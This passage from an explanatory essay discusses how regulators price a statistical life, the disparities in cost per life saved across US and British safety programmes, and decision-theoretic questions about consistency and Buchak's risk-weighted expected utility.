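They also found that the exact value of a life seldom mattered. Only 11 of the 57 costs fell between 170,000 dollars and 3 million, the widest range of values they took from two reviews of the evidence. The other programmes were clearly worth having or clearly not, whichever value in that range an analyst chose. This weakens a common objection to a uniform price, that estimates of the VSL vary too widely to be useful.

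Graham and Vaupel warned that their comparison was crude. In their table, estimates for compulsory air bags range from zero to $408,000 per life saved, so part of the variation between programmes must come from differences between analysts. But the gap between NHTSA and OSHA is far too large for those differences alone to explain. Tightening OSHA's limit on benzene, a carcinogen, from 10 parts per million to 1 cost about $102 million per life saved.

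Spending on that scale may even cause deaths. Poorer people tend to have worse health, so a regulation that makes people poorer also kills some of them. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* estimates that a life-saving measure starts to raise the death rate when it costs about $108.5 million per life saved in 2019 dollars, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million. The benzene figure is in dollars of around 1980, so it would be roughly three times as high in 2019 dollars. The estimated threshold sets the same ceiling for every hazard, but spending per life can vary by any amount below it.

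Official figures showed a similar spread. In 1992 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used analyses from the 1970s and 1980s to rank 50 regulations by cost per life saved, which ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to billions.

The largest comparison, Tengs and colleagues' *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and adjusted them to a common definition, the net cost per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against fatal injuries and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. Individual measures ranged from those that saved more money than they cost to those that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

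In a 1996 study of 185 of the measures, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving the same money to the most effective ones would save another 60,200 lives a year. They also estimated that the country could save as many lives as before while spending $31.1 billion less a year. Graham, who in 2001 took charge of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

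### Heinzerling's criticism

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) reports that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental rules that would have come from the EPA, and that the EPA had never put 79 of them into effect. Tengs later testified that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 rules that never took effect as wholly or partly in force. Tengs explained that firms might have adopted some of these controls without a rule, but Heinzerling doubts that firms would volunteer for anything so expensive. If they did not, the study's hypothetical reallocation included money that nobody was spending.

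The most expensive item in the 1995 list, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that the EPA had never proposed. Several measures appeared more than once with very different costs. Controls on arsenic from glass plants cost $2.3 million per year of life saved in one entry and $51 million in another. The 1996 list had five entries for radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs put the cost of that control at $2.8 million a year for at most one life saved every decade, or $28 million per life.

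Heinzerling also objects that the studies counted only deaths and discounted future years of life. They gave a rule no credit for also preventing infertility, lung disease or damage to a river. Their discount rate was 5 per cent a year, which reduces the last of a 35-year-old's remaining 42 years to about an eighth of a year. Cancer usually kills late in life and long after the exposure, so both choices made controls on toxic substances look worse.

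Her criticism greatly weakens the figure of 60,200, and weakens Graham's use of it even more. By the study's own numbers, more than half the gain came from medicine, for instance from doctors advising more patients to stop smoking. About 5 per cent came from toxic controls, and less than 2 per cent from moving money within the EPA, so even someone who believed every number would have had little reason to blame environmental regulators.

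The case for a uniform price still holds. When the EPA rejected controls because they cost too much for the lives they would save, it acted roughly in line with that case. And if cheap medical measures really were going unused while other programmes spent millions per life, some people who died could have been saved at no extra cost, whoever was to blame.

Heinzerling also asks why the reallocation stopped at life-saving programmes and left out tobacco subsidies, bombers and leaf blowers. A ranking by cost per life cannot be used to answer this, because it compares only ways of saving lives. A VSL allows the wider comparison, since it sets the value of saving a life against everything else that money buys.

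### A price per life or per year of life

The dispute over life-years affects what a uniform price would be. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a statistical life at 14.1 million dollars in 2026 (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS divides this by the 23.1 years that a 40-year-old has left, after discounting at 3 per cent a year, to get a value of 611,000 dollars for one year of life.

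Graham and Vaupel estimated that car crash victims lose 41 years of life on average and cancer victims lose 16, or about 23 and 13 years when discounted at 3 per cent. An agency that uses a constant price per life would value preventing either death at 14.1 million dollars, while one that uses a constant price per discounted year would value preventing the crash death at about 14.3 million and the cancer death at about 7.7 million. An agency cannot hold both prices constant, and its choice affects how much money goes to roads and how much to clean air.

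In Graham and Vaupel's data, measuring cost per year of life saved instead of cost per life saved hardly changed the ranking of programmes, since the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. It did widen the gaps between programmes. The median OSHA programme cost about 190 times as much as the median NHTSA programme per life saved, but over 400 times as much per year of life saved.

In 2024 the CPSC adopted guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about 26 million dollars according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. This would have put a higher price on each life saved from hazards that mostly threaten children, such as toys and cots. The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites an objection from the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach.

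### Do the disparities persist?

Official prices for a life saved now agree closely. For 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.0 million and the Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million. But the law often bars agencies from basing their decisions on a comparison of costs and benefits, so agencies that use similar prices in their analyses may still spend different amounts to save a life.

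Environmental rules are not always expensive. The EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in the air in 2024. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* gives the EPA's central estimate of the cost as about 590 million dollars in 2032, and the number of deaths averted that year as 2,000 or more. That is at most 295,000 dollars per life, about a fiftieth of the figure HHS would use for 2032. Refusing a rule like this while paying several million dollars per life for road improvements would be the reverse of the pattern Tengs and Graham complained about.

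In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its analysis of a gas turbine rule, arguing mainly that earlier estimates had made the benefits look more certain than they were. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They add that in the same analysis the EPA still states the costs to industry in dollars and discusses their uncertainty in only six lines. Hubbell once led the team that developed the EPA's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work, but anyone can check the comparison with costs.

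The EPA denies that it is ignoring health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," it said in a statement quoted by The Republic. Officials can indeed weigh things they have not priced, but Robinson worries about what happens in practice when a reader sees a cost in dollars and a blank where the benefit should be. Viscusi told Planet Detroit that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented". DOT analysts now count 14.2 million dollars for each death averted on the road, while EPA analysts assign no dollar value to a death averted by cleaner air.

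If the evidence about fine particles were weak, the consistent response would be to lower the estimate of deaths averted, or widen its range, and keep the same price per life. Doubt about how many people a measure will save is not a reason to value each of them differently.

### Should one office compare everything?

Hansson argues that each sector's risks are connected to its other business, and he also objects to common standards on political grounds. Each sector makes decisions in its own ways, often through bargaining and compromise, and a single calculation for all of them would override these. He thinks such a calculation is incompatible with democracy as people know it.

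Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, proposed something close to what Hansson fears. *Valuing Birds in the Bush* (Lucas 2002) describes his plan for a prestigious and fairly independent body within the executive that would bring "uniformity and rationality" to the regulation of risk. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the politics of science, named it the "superagency" and called it undemocratic. Breyer answered that an institution can also earn democratic legitimacy by serving the public's underlying interests efficiently, even if it does not follow every change in the public mood. Lucas thinks Jasanoff's charge is partly fair, and suspects that the plan assumes there is only one rational view of each risk.

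Defenders of a uniform price reply that decisions imply a price on life even when the people making them refuse to compare. Elvik borrows another example from Hills and Jones-Lee. Two transport projects each cost 5 million, and a minister can build only one. Project A saves 450,000 a year in vehicle running costs and one life. Project B saves 150,000 and four lives. A minister who picks A gives up three lives for 300,000, so she has valued each at no more than 100,000, even if that figure would horrify her. Pollution limits and targets for road deaths also imply a price on life, because meeting them costs money and going further would cost more.

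The reply correctly shows that the minister has made a trade, but a form of Hansson's point still applies, because 100,000 is the right price only if she was trading only lives and running costs. If project A also reconnected an isolated town, her choice would reveal much less about what she thinks a life is worth.

The two positions are closer than they look, because each sector can keep its own procedures and still publish what it pays for each death averted. Where the figures differ widely, the officials responsible can name the concern that explains the gap and say whether it justifies saving fewer lives. In 1981, Graham and Vaupel accepted that some causes of death may deserve more spending, for instance because they are more painful or less voluntary, and asked how much more was reasonable. Pain might justify paying twice as much to avert a death, but it is hard to see how it could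 justify paying 190 times as much.

None of this requires anyone to state the value of a life in dollars. Officials can rank measures by cost per death averted and work down the list until the money runs out. The road safety researcher Ezra Hauer, whom Elvik cites, explains that this is enough under two conditions. First, the measures must prevent harms of the same severity, or one measure must be at least as good as the other on every kind of harm. Second, there must be no need to know when a measure has become too expensive.

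Road safety often fails the first condition, since one measure may prevent more injuries and another more deaths. Some American states deal with this by giving each kind of accident a weight. An accident that only damages property counts as 1, while a fatal accident counts as 10 in Massachusetts and 292.8 in Ohio. Hauer finds it hard to believe that people in Ohio care 29 times as much about fatal accidents as people in Massachusetts do. Hansson's objection cannot explain this gap, because both states are making the same kind of decision about the same hazard.

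## Which differences between hazards justify different treatment?

The case for a uniform price assumes that preventing a death from one hazard is exactly as good as preventing a death from any other. Many people doubt this once they know who is dying and how. When Wolff wrote *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, for example, suicides made up about two thirds of deaths on British railways. Trespassers, both adults and children, were the next largest group, and passengers killed in train accidents were probably less than 3 per cent.

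Wolff suspects that the industry unofficially spends much more to prevent some of these deaths than others. Passengers, workers and child trespassers probably come first, and adult trespassers and suicides last.

### Responsibility

Wolff explains this ranking by comparing the railway to a parent. Parents often spend more on their children's safety than on their own, partly because they are responsible for their children. A railway is similarly responsible for its passengers and staff. An adult who climbs a fence to cross the line is partly responsible for what happens to him, but a child is less able to judge the danger.

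On this view, a railway can spend less on adult trespassers without implying that their lives are worth less. Like the EPA, Wolff blames the usual name for the figure, and he suggests pricing a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 instead. At 1 million pounds per death prevented, a railway could pay one pound to spare an adult trespasser that risk and, say, two pounds to spare a passenger. Under the new wording, however, the railway would still spend 1.9 million pounds to save one passenger but refuse to spend 1.1 million to save one trespasser.

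A railway's special duty to its passengers gives it a reason to spend more on their safety. That duty does not obviously justify the government moving money from roads to railways, because the government also has duties to drivers and bus passengers. A person's choice to trespass is a more general reason, because it may affect how much anyone should spend on protecting him.

Whether someone is to blame for a hazard may also matter. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff imagines three fatal house fires, one caused by a rat gnawing through a wire, one by a careless electrician, and one by an arsonist who pours petrol through the letterbox. The deaths are equally gruesome, but a society might spend more on stopping arson even if safety checks on wiring would save more people. Wolff doubts that spending on catching murderers and preventing terrorism could be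 justified if each life saved were valued at 1 million pounds.

He offers two explanations. People may find malice outrageous and want to stop it for that reason, or they may fear that nobody can predict what an arsonist will do. Only outrage is a reason to treat equal risks differently. If the probability is unknown, the two risks may not be equal, and the same worry would apply to sharks near a beach, which nobody blames. Dread and unfamiliarity are more disputed grounds for different treatment, because some people think fear is itself a harm worth paying to reduce, while others think we should respond to exaggerated fear with better information.

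### Who bears the risk and who gains

Comparing total risks with total benefits hides who bears the danger, as when a factory endangers its neighbours and benefits its customers. Hansson therefore proposes that each person has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. He thinks that, apart from exceptional cases, only the person's own interest can outweigh this right. The factory's defenders would have to explain why each person it endangers may be exposed, and showing that the risk is small or the benefits are large would not be enough.

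Suppose a plant adds two micromorts a year to the risk of each of its 1,000 neighbours and saves each of its 100,000 customers one dollar a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of 14.20 dollars per micromort, the risk costs 28,400 dollars a year and the benefit is 100,000, so a comparison of totals favours the plant. But a neighbour who is also a customer gains one dollar and bears a risk worth 28.40. If the owner pays each neighbour 30 dollars a year, every neighbour comes out ahead and 70,000 dollars of the benefit remain. The plant then satisfies Hansson's condition, provided the neighbours would want no more than 14.20 dollars per micromort.

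Hansson points out that economists are usually stricter about money than risk analysts are about danger. Most economists would not call it an improvement to take money from a rich man against his will and give it to a poor woman, but risk analysts may approve of endangering the woman against her will because the rich man gains enough from it.

Without exceptions, Hansson's right not to be put at risk by others would forbid much of ordinary life, since even careful drivers put pedestrians at some risk. But pedestrians also depend on ambulances, buses and lorries, so a general permission to drive carefully probably benefits nearly everyone. A permission to drive drunk is much harder to justify this way.

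The commuter from the earlier example can answer her neighbour that she chooses to drive and benefits from it, while the reactor's owner would put her at risk without asking. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because other drivers impose part of her risk on the road and she would probably use some of the reactor's electricity.

Concerns about consent and distribution also justify a strict limit on imposed risks, like the one HSE sets for the public, better than they justify spending more to reduce those risks. Once the owner has compensated the neighbours and they have agreed to the risk, most of the objection no longer applies. A regulator would need another reason to keep spending ten times as much to protect them.

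### Trading one death against another

Economists have tested whether the public wants to pay more to prevent some deaths than others. One method is to ask people to choose between two safety programmes that cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths in different settings. The researchers then change the number of deaths one programme prevents until the person thinks the programmes are equally good. Someone who thinks preventing 20 deaths on the Underground is as good as preventing 30 on the roads values preventing an Underground death 1.5 times as much as preventing a road death.

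After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how people value safety on the Underground and on the roads. In 1994 the researchers held 30 group sessions with people who used both the Underground and cars. They asked whether it was better to prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years in small Underground accidents or the same number in small road accidents. Of the 218 who answered, 41 per cent preferred the Underground programme, 15 per cent preferred the road programme and 44 per cent thought them equally good. On average, they valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as highly as preventing a road death. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and found that the possibility of large accidents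 contributed nothing.

The researchers later decided that they had averaged the answers badly. Suppose one person values preventing Underground deaths at twice the value of preventing road deaths, and another values it at half. Their views cancel out, yet the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests a premium for the Underground. Averaging the inverse ratios also gives 1.25, which suggests a premium for the roads. The researchers now give each person's preferred setting a score of 1 and the other setting a fraction, average the scores for each setting, and divide the Underground average by the road average. In this example both settings average 0.75, so the ratio is 1. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) report in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* that the new method reduces the Underground premium from 1.51 to 1.16, which they regard as effectively no premium.

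Later studies of mainline railways gave similar results. In 1998 a larger team that included Jones-Lee and Loomes interviewed 130 people in England and Wales, and the value of preventing a rail death was 0.83 times the value for a road death. The values for fires at home and in public places were also lower than for roads. The next year a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. When the team repeated the study in 2000 with 150 people from the London commuter area, many of them regular rail users, the rail-to-road ratio rose only to 1.003. Among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train, it was 1.157.

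Jones-Lee and Spackman think rail's low starting risk explains why it did not get a clear premium. People may worry more about accidents they cannot control, but they also know that trains are much safer than cars, and may prefer to spend money where the danger is greater. A ratio near 1 therefore does not prove that people see no difference between the two kinds of death, because two differences may offset each other.

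British Rail had meanwhile relied on expert judgment. In 1994 it set a price of 2 million pounds for preventing each death in situations where people had little control, large numbers were at risk or the risk was already high. This was 2.8 times the road figure, which it used for other accidents. In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, adopted the road figure for every case.

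The board then wanted to know what to do about people who behaved irresponsibly or illegally, who made up more than three quarters of railway deaths. In 2006 researchers interviewed 1,033 people at home and surveyed another 1,957 online, asking them to compare programmes that would each prevent ten deaths over ten years. The table shows the pooled results for several kinds of victim. The baseline, with a value of 1, is an adult passenger behaving responsibly who dies in a train accident that kills nobody else.

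| Victim | Relative value of preventing the death |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger who trips and falls from the platform while behaving responsibly | 0.86 |
| Child trespasser taking a short cut | 0.70 |
| Child trespasser committing vandalism | 0.51 |
| Adult trespasser taking a short cut | 0.41 |
| Adult passenger leaning out of a window | 0.40 |
| Adult who jumps from the platform to end their life | 0.34 |
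| Drunk adult passenger who falls from the platform | 0.33 |

On average, then, preventing the deaths of ten adults taking a short cut was about as good as preventing the deaths of four passengers. This is close to the ranking Wolff suspected the industry of using. The researchers recommended paying the full road figure where the victim was not to blame or was a child not committing vandalism, and about 40 per cent of it where the victim had behaved irresponsibly or illegally. The board kept the same figure for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could defend a lower one in court.

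Surveys like these can be unreliable. In a 2007 online study of injuries, 240 of 1,098 people gave answers implying that an injury needing no hospital visit was worse than one that meant a night in hospital and a longer recovery. The 2006 results are more trustworthy because the online answers closely matched those given face to face. The largest difference in these studies, between the passenger and the drunk, is about three to one, far below the 190-fold gap that Graham and Vaupel found between workplace and road safety rules.

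Surveys can show which differences people care about, but not whether they are right to care about them.

### Describing the outcomes

If differences like these count, it becomes hard to call any set of choices inconsistent, because anyone can find some difference between two outcomes. The commuter whose trades left her 45 dollars poorer with the same chance of dying can say that dying in a reactor accident and dying in a road accident are different outcomes.

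Even the money pump's cycle, from the reactor to the motorway to the chemical works and back, can disappear in this way. Suppose the woman counts living by the reactor after turning down the motorway as a different outcome from living by it after turning down the chemical works. She can then rank her four outcomes consistently, from best to worst, as the reactor after turning down the chemical works, the chemical works, the motorway, and the reactor after turning down the motorway. Her preferences no longer form a cycle, but she would still pay 300 dollars to end up in the house where she started.

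Sometimes a new description is plainly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who takes the smaller of two slices of cake, but takes the middle slice when there is a larger one as well. Her preference between the first two slices seems to reverse. But if she is politely leaving the largest slice for someone else, her choices are consistent, because taking the middle slice means taking the largest only when there are two.

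*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) traces the worry about redescribing outcomes through several decades of decision theory. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on how people may describe outcomes, "the theory becomes empty".

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known answer in *Weighing Goods* (1991), arguing that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a good reason to care about which slices remain, so the guest is consistent. The woman by the reactor has no comparable reason to care which house she turned down, so the outcome is the same either way and her preferences still form a cycle. By the same rule, the commuter may treat the two deaths as different if the reactor's owner is imposing a risk on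 her without her consent, but not merely because the words "reactor" and "road" are different.

How much Broome's rule excludes depends on what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, in which a preference is rational if it fits with the person's other attitudes, from a thick sense, in which there must also be good reason for those attitudes. In the thin sense, the rule excludes very little, because the woman's four outcomes already fit together. It excludes more in the thick sense, but then someone has to judge which reasons are good. That means judging what a person should want, which coherence norms were supposed to leave open.

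Broome accepts that rationality sometimes requires a person to be indifferent between two things. So the neighbour would have to show that the way the commuter might die gives her no good reason to prefer one risk to the other.

The philosopher James Dreier also objected that a good reason for a choice may not be the person's own reason. If Sen's guest knows nothing about manners and is choosing at random, Broome's rule would excuse a real inconsistency. An alternative is to treat outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other, and Dreier suggests asking her. Baccelli and Mongin think this principle is better, but warn that it can be hard to apply. Someone may not recognise the distinction a theorist draws on her behalf, or may recognise it and not care.

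### Testing a cited difference

A workable test of whether a difference between hazards justifies treating them differently is whether the person who cites it applies it to every hazard that shares it, and still stands by it when she sees what is lost by acting on it.

Baccelli and Mongin argue that someone who justifies a choice by a particular consideration must apply that consideration wherever it arises. If she explains an odd choice between lotteries by the regret she would feel at drawing a particular losing ticket, she must also count regret for every other ticket on which the other lottery would have done better, and the full calculation may not support her choice. The same reasoning applies to risks of death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the ordinary figure. If the reason is the long illness before death, HSE should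 also place a higher value on preventing deaths from other long illnesses.

The requirement to consider what is given up matters because people often misjudge the size of a risk or don't know what they are giving up to reduce it. When researchers asked around 1,000 British people how many passengers die in railway accidents each year, the average answer, excluding a few extreme ones, was 99. According to Wolff, the true figure was about 6. After a broken rail caused a crash that killed four people at Hatfield, the railways imposed speed restrictions across the network and many passengers switched to cars. By one estimate, this led to as many as five extra road deaths in the first month. A supporter of the restrictions might still favor them after learning this, but she has to take it into account.

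This test requires less judgment about values than Broome's rule. A person with very unusual values can pass it if she applies them consistently and accepts what she gives up by doing so. Her critics would then have to argue that her values are wrong, since they could not call her inconsistent.

Placing a lower value on preventing the deaths of adult trespassers can be justified. In the 2006 results, the values for an adult taking a short cut, leaning out of a window or falling while drunk were all between 0.33 and 0.41, so having a ticket made little difference for an adult who had behaved recklessly. Preventing a child's death was valued more highly than preventing the death of an adult who did the same thing. The trade-off was also explicit, since the questions asked people to give up some deaths prevented for others. The figures are averages, so they don't show that any one person was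 consistent, but someone who held all these views would be. To stay consistent, she would also have to support a lower value for protecting reckless drivers from themselves, which the British road figure does not include. And if she excuses children because they are less able to judge the danger, she needs to ask whether the same is true of many people who are suicidal, whose deaths were valued at only 0.34.

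An argument for a British rail safety system fails. Two decades ago, officials were considering a form of automatic train protection that would in theory stop any train from passing a red signal. The lowest estimate of its cost was 3.6 billion pounds, and even its defenders admitted that it would cost nearly 100 million pounds for each passenger's life saved. The usual British figure for preventing a death was a little over 1 million pounds, and about 3,500 people were dying on the roads each year.

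Suppose a supporter says that rail passengers deserve more protection because they have no control over the train. Bus passengers and children in the back seat of a car have no control either. If the supporter would not spend 100 million pounds to save one of them, lack of control cannot explain her choice. She would also have to accept that, at the ordinary price, the same money could save close to 100 people elsewhere. The studies of rail and Underground users offer her little support, because even the original Underground premium was only 1.51.

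The system might still have been worth building for other reasons. *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* notes that by then most of the system's defenders were relying on its expected commercial and performance benefits, and only a comparison that included those benefits could show whether they were right.

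## May a rational person be cautious in one domain and bold in another?

A person who pays more to avoid a risk of death that others impose on her than one she chooses is acting on her values. But two people can agree about how good every outcome is and still disagree about which gambles to take, and one person may gamble differently in different parts of her life. Suppose someone keeps all her savings in one volatile share, yet turns down a useful operation because it has a small chance of going wrong. She is bold with money and cautious with her health, and her considered judgments about how much each matters to her do not explain the difference.

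Orthodox expected utility theory does not allow for this kind of caution, so we need a theory that does before we can say whether she is making a mistake.

### Weighting the chance of something better

The best-known theory of this kind is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak sets out in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. It starts from a different way of writing expected utility. A gamble with two outcomes is worth its worst outcome plus the probability p of the better one times the gain:

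u(worst) + p·[u(best) − u(worst)].

Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the person's risk function:

u(worst) + r(p)·[u(best) − u(worst)].

The risk function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 0.5 chance of something better gets a weight of 0.25, so the person is cautious. If r(p) is the square root of p, the same chance gets a weight of about 0.71, so the person is bold.

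With more than two outcomes, the calculation goes up in steps. Buchak's example is a gamble that pays 1 dollar with probability ½, and 2 or 4 dollars with probability ¼ each. The player is sure of 1 dollar, has a ½ chance of at least 1 dollar more, and a ¼ chance of 2 dollars beyond that. The table shows what this gamble and a coin flip for 0 or 100 dollars are worth to three people who value money in proportion to its amount.

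| Risk function | Coin flip for 0 or 100 | Gamble on 1, 2 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 50 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| r(p) = p² | 25 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.375 |
| r(p) = √p | 70.7 | 1 + 0.707 + 1 = 2.707 |

All three agree about the odds and the value of every prize. Buchak thinks they may all be rational. On her view, a person who knows what she wants and how likely each action is to get it still has to decide how much of a chance of doing very well to give up for protection against doing badly.

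Buchak developed her theory because many sensible people have preferences that no assignment of values can reconcile with expected utility. Maurice Allais gave the most famous example in 1953. Most people would rather have a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars than an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Most would also rather have 1 million for certain than an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If nothing is worth 0, the first preference implies that 0.1·u(5 million) is greater than 0.11·u(1 million), and the second implies that it is smaller. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. If 1 million is worth 1, 5 million is worth 2, and r(p) = p², the 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of 1 million is worth 0.0121. The certain 1 million is worth 1 and the gamble against it is worth 0.9901,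 so a person with these values and this risk function chooses as most people do.

Buchak also has an answer to the worry that nobody can measure how much outcomes matter to a person without relying on the gambles she accepts. Suppose a woman is indifferent between these two bets on a coin:

- 10 dollars on heads and 150 on tails
- 0 dollars on heads and 170 on tails

For Buchak's cautious woman, an extra 10 dollars on heads makes up for 20 fewer on tails. She is also indifferent if both heads prizes rise by 100 dollars, so the step from 100 to 110 seems to matter to her as much as the step from 0 to 10. When the tails prizes fall to 50 and 70, she is still indifferent between 10 on heads with 50 on tails and 0 on heads with 70 on tails. Under expected utility, two steps that matter equally in one bet must matter equally in every bet, so she must also be indifferent between 110 on heads with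 50 on tails and 100 on heads with 70 on tails. But she prefers the second of these, because tails is now the worse result and losing 20 dollars there matters more to her.

Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and has r(½) = ⅓ has exactly these preferences, and values the last two bets at 70 and 80. Buchak requires matching steps to keep matching only among bets that rank heads and tails in the same order. We can learn how much each dollar matters to a person from bets with the same order, and how cautious the person is from what happens when the order changes. Buchak proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy her axioms has exactly one probability function and one risk function, and a utility function that is fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

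### Why the same function every time?

Buchak lets each person have her own risk function but requires her to use it for every gamble she faces. The philosopher Brad Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality* (2014), asks why. He imagines three American states with different traffic laws. In Ohio, drivers must obey the posted speed limit. In California, a driver may depart from the limit however she likes, as long as she does so the same way every time. In Nevada, drivers need only respond to the limit in a way that fits the occasion.

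Expected utility theory requires everyone to weight outcomes by their probabilities, while Buchak's theory lets people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. Buchak's theory is more permissive, but in one respect it is harder to justify. Defenders of expected utility can argue that a person should weight outcomes the same way in every domain because only that way is correct. Defenders of Buchak's theory accept more than one way as rational, so they need some other reason to insist that a person who is cautious in one domain must be equally cautious in all of them.

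Armendt's main example concerns the size of the stakes. One gamble offers him 10 units of value with probability p and −10 otherwise, where 10 units is something like an unexpected 100 dollars. The other offers a billion units or minus a billion, with the loss being something like slow death by torture. With p = ½ and r(½) = 0.4, Buchak's formula makes the first gamble worth −2 and the second worth −200 million. In both cases, caution lowers the worth by a tenth of the gap between the outcomes. Armendt asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second.

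Many people will feel that it would not be. But the figure of minus a billion already includes everything bad about torture, and it is hard to imagine the gamble without counting some of that badness twice. The example raises a fair question about Buchak's theory but is weak evidence for an answer.

Armendt also discusses how people treat gains and losses. People often take a sure gain of 490 dollars over an even chance of gaining 1,000, yet prefer an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 490. If they value money in proportion to its amount, the first choice requires r(½) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51. Armendt does not claim that this pattern is rational. He notes that a change of wording can lead people to treat the same result as a gain or a loss, and that nobody should defend being swayed in this way. But he thinks a rational person might care where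 she started from.

Armendt reports Buchak's reply in *Risk and Rationality*, which suggests it is doubtful that a person with different risk functions in different domains could compare gambles across them. The first axiom of Buchak's theory is that a person can compare any two gambles. If this person could compare them, something would have to explain why different norms guide her in each domain. Armendt answers that the single risk function does not seem to come entirely from comparability. He adds that a norm that lets caution vary between regions may still be one norm, just as Nevada's law is one law.

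### Selling at 41 and buying back at 59

A more concrete argument for uniformity is meant to show that a person with two risk functions will lose money. Suppose the commuter has r(½) = 0.4 for gambles over cash and r(½) = 0.6 for gambles over travel. She owns a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a coin lands heads. A half chance of 100 dollars is worth 40 to her, so she sells the ticket to a dealer for 41. The dealer then offers her a ticket on the same toss that pays a rail voucher, which she values at 100 dollars. A half chance of the voucher is worth 60 to her, so she buys this ticket for 59.

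| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the cash ticket | 100 | 0 |
| She makes both trades | 41 − 59 + 100 = 82 | 41 − 59 = −18 |

If she can swap the voucher for 100 dollars, she has in effect sold a 50% chance of 100 dollars for 41 dollars and bought the same chance back for 59, so she is 18 dollars worse off however the coin lands.

The argument assumes that she can trade cash for travel and that she values both on a single scale. If she could not put a dollar value on the voucher, the dealer could not be sure of a profit, and nobody could say that she had lost $18. These assumptions are reasonable for rail vouchers but less so for eyesight.

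It also assumes that she decides on each trade separately. If the dealer offered both at once, she would compare a gamble that pays 82 or −18 with one that pays 100 or 0. These are worth 22 and 40 if r(½) = 0.4, and 42 and 60 if r(½) = 0.6, so she would refuse the package under either function.

People who make each risky decision separately can end up worse off even if their attitude to risk is the same everywhere. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), the economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved that for almost anyone who decides this way, there is some pair of simple gambles where they will choose a combination that is worse than another they could have had. The only exceptions are people whose caution about a gamble does not depend on how much money they already have.

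Rabin and Weizsäcker also ran a real-money experiment based on a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original problem, people choose between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of gaining 1,000, and also between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Many take the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. The two options they rejected together give a 25 per cent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 750. In the real-money experiment, 28 per cent of participants chose the worse combination.

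A person with a single risk function can also lose 18 dollars to the dealer. Suppose her r(½) is 0.4 in every domain, and she owns one ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads and another that pays 100 on tails. Together they guarantee her 100. If she values the tickets separately, each is worth 40 to her, so she sells them for 41 each and has 82.

In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak answers that her theory does not tell anyone to value tickets this way, because the value a smaller gamble adds depends on the larger gamble that contains it. If the woman sells her heads ticket for 41 dollars and keeps the tails ticket, she will have 41 on heads and 141 on tails, which is worth 81 to her. That is less than the 100 she is sure to get by keeping both tickets, so she refuses. She would pay up to 40 dollars for a heads ticket if she owned nothing else, and up to 60 if she already owned the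 tails ticket, because the two together remove all her risk. So one risk function can produce both prices in the dealer's scheme.

### Looking ahead

This reply is not enough for the commuter with two risk functions. After selling her cash ticket, she has a certain 41 dollars. Buying the travel ticket would leave her with 82 or −18, a gamble worth 42 by her bolder function, so she buys it even though she has taken her whole position into account. Looking ahead before the first trade would protect her. If she knows that she will buy the travel ticket once she has sold the cash one, she can see that selling leads to a gamble worth 22 by her cautious function, less than the 40 that the cash ticket is worth.

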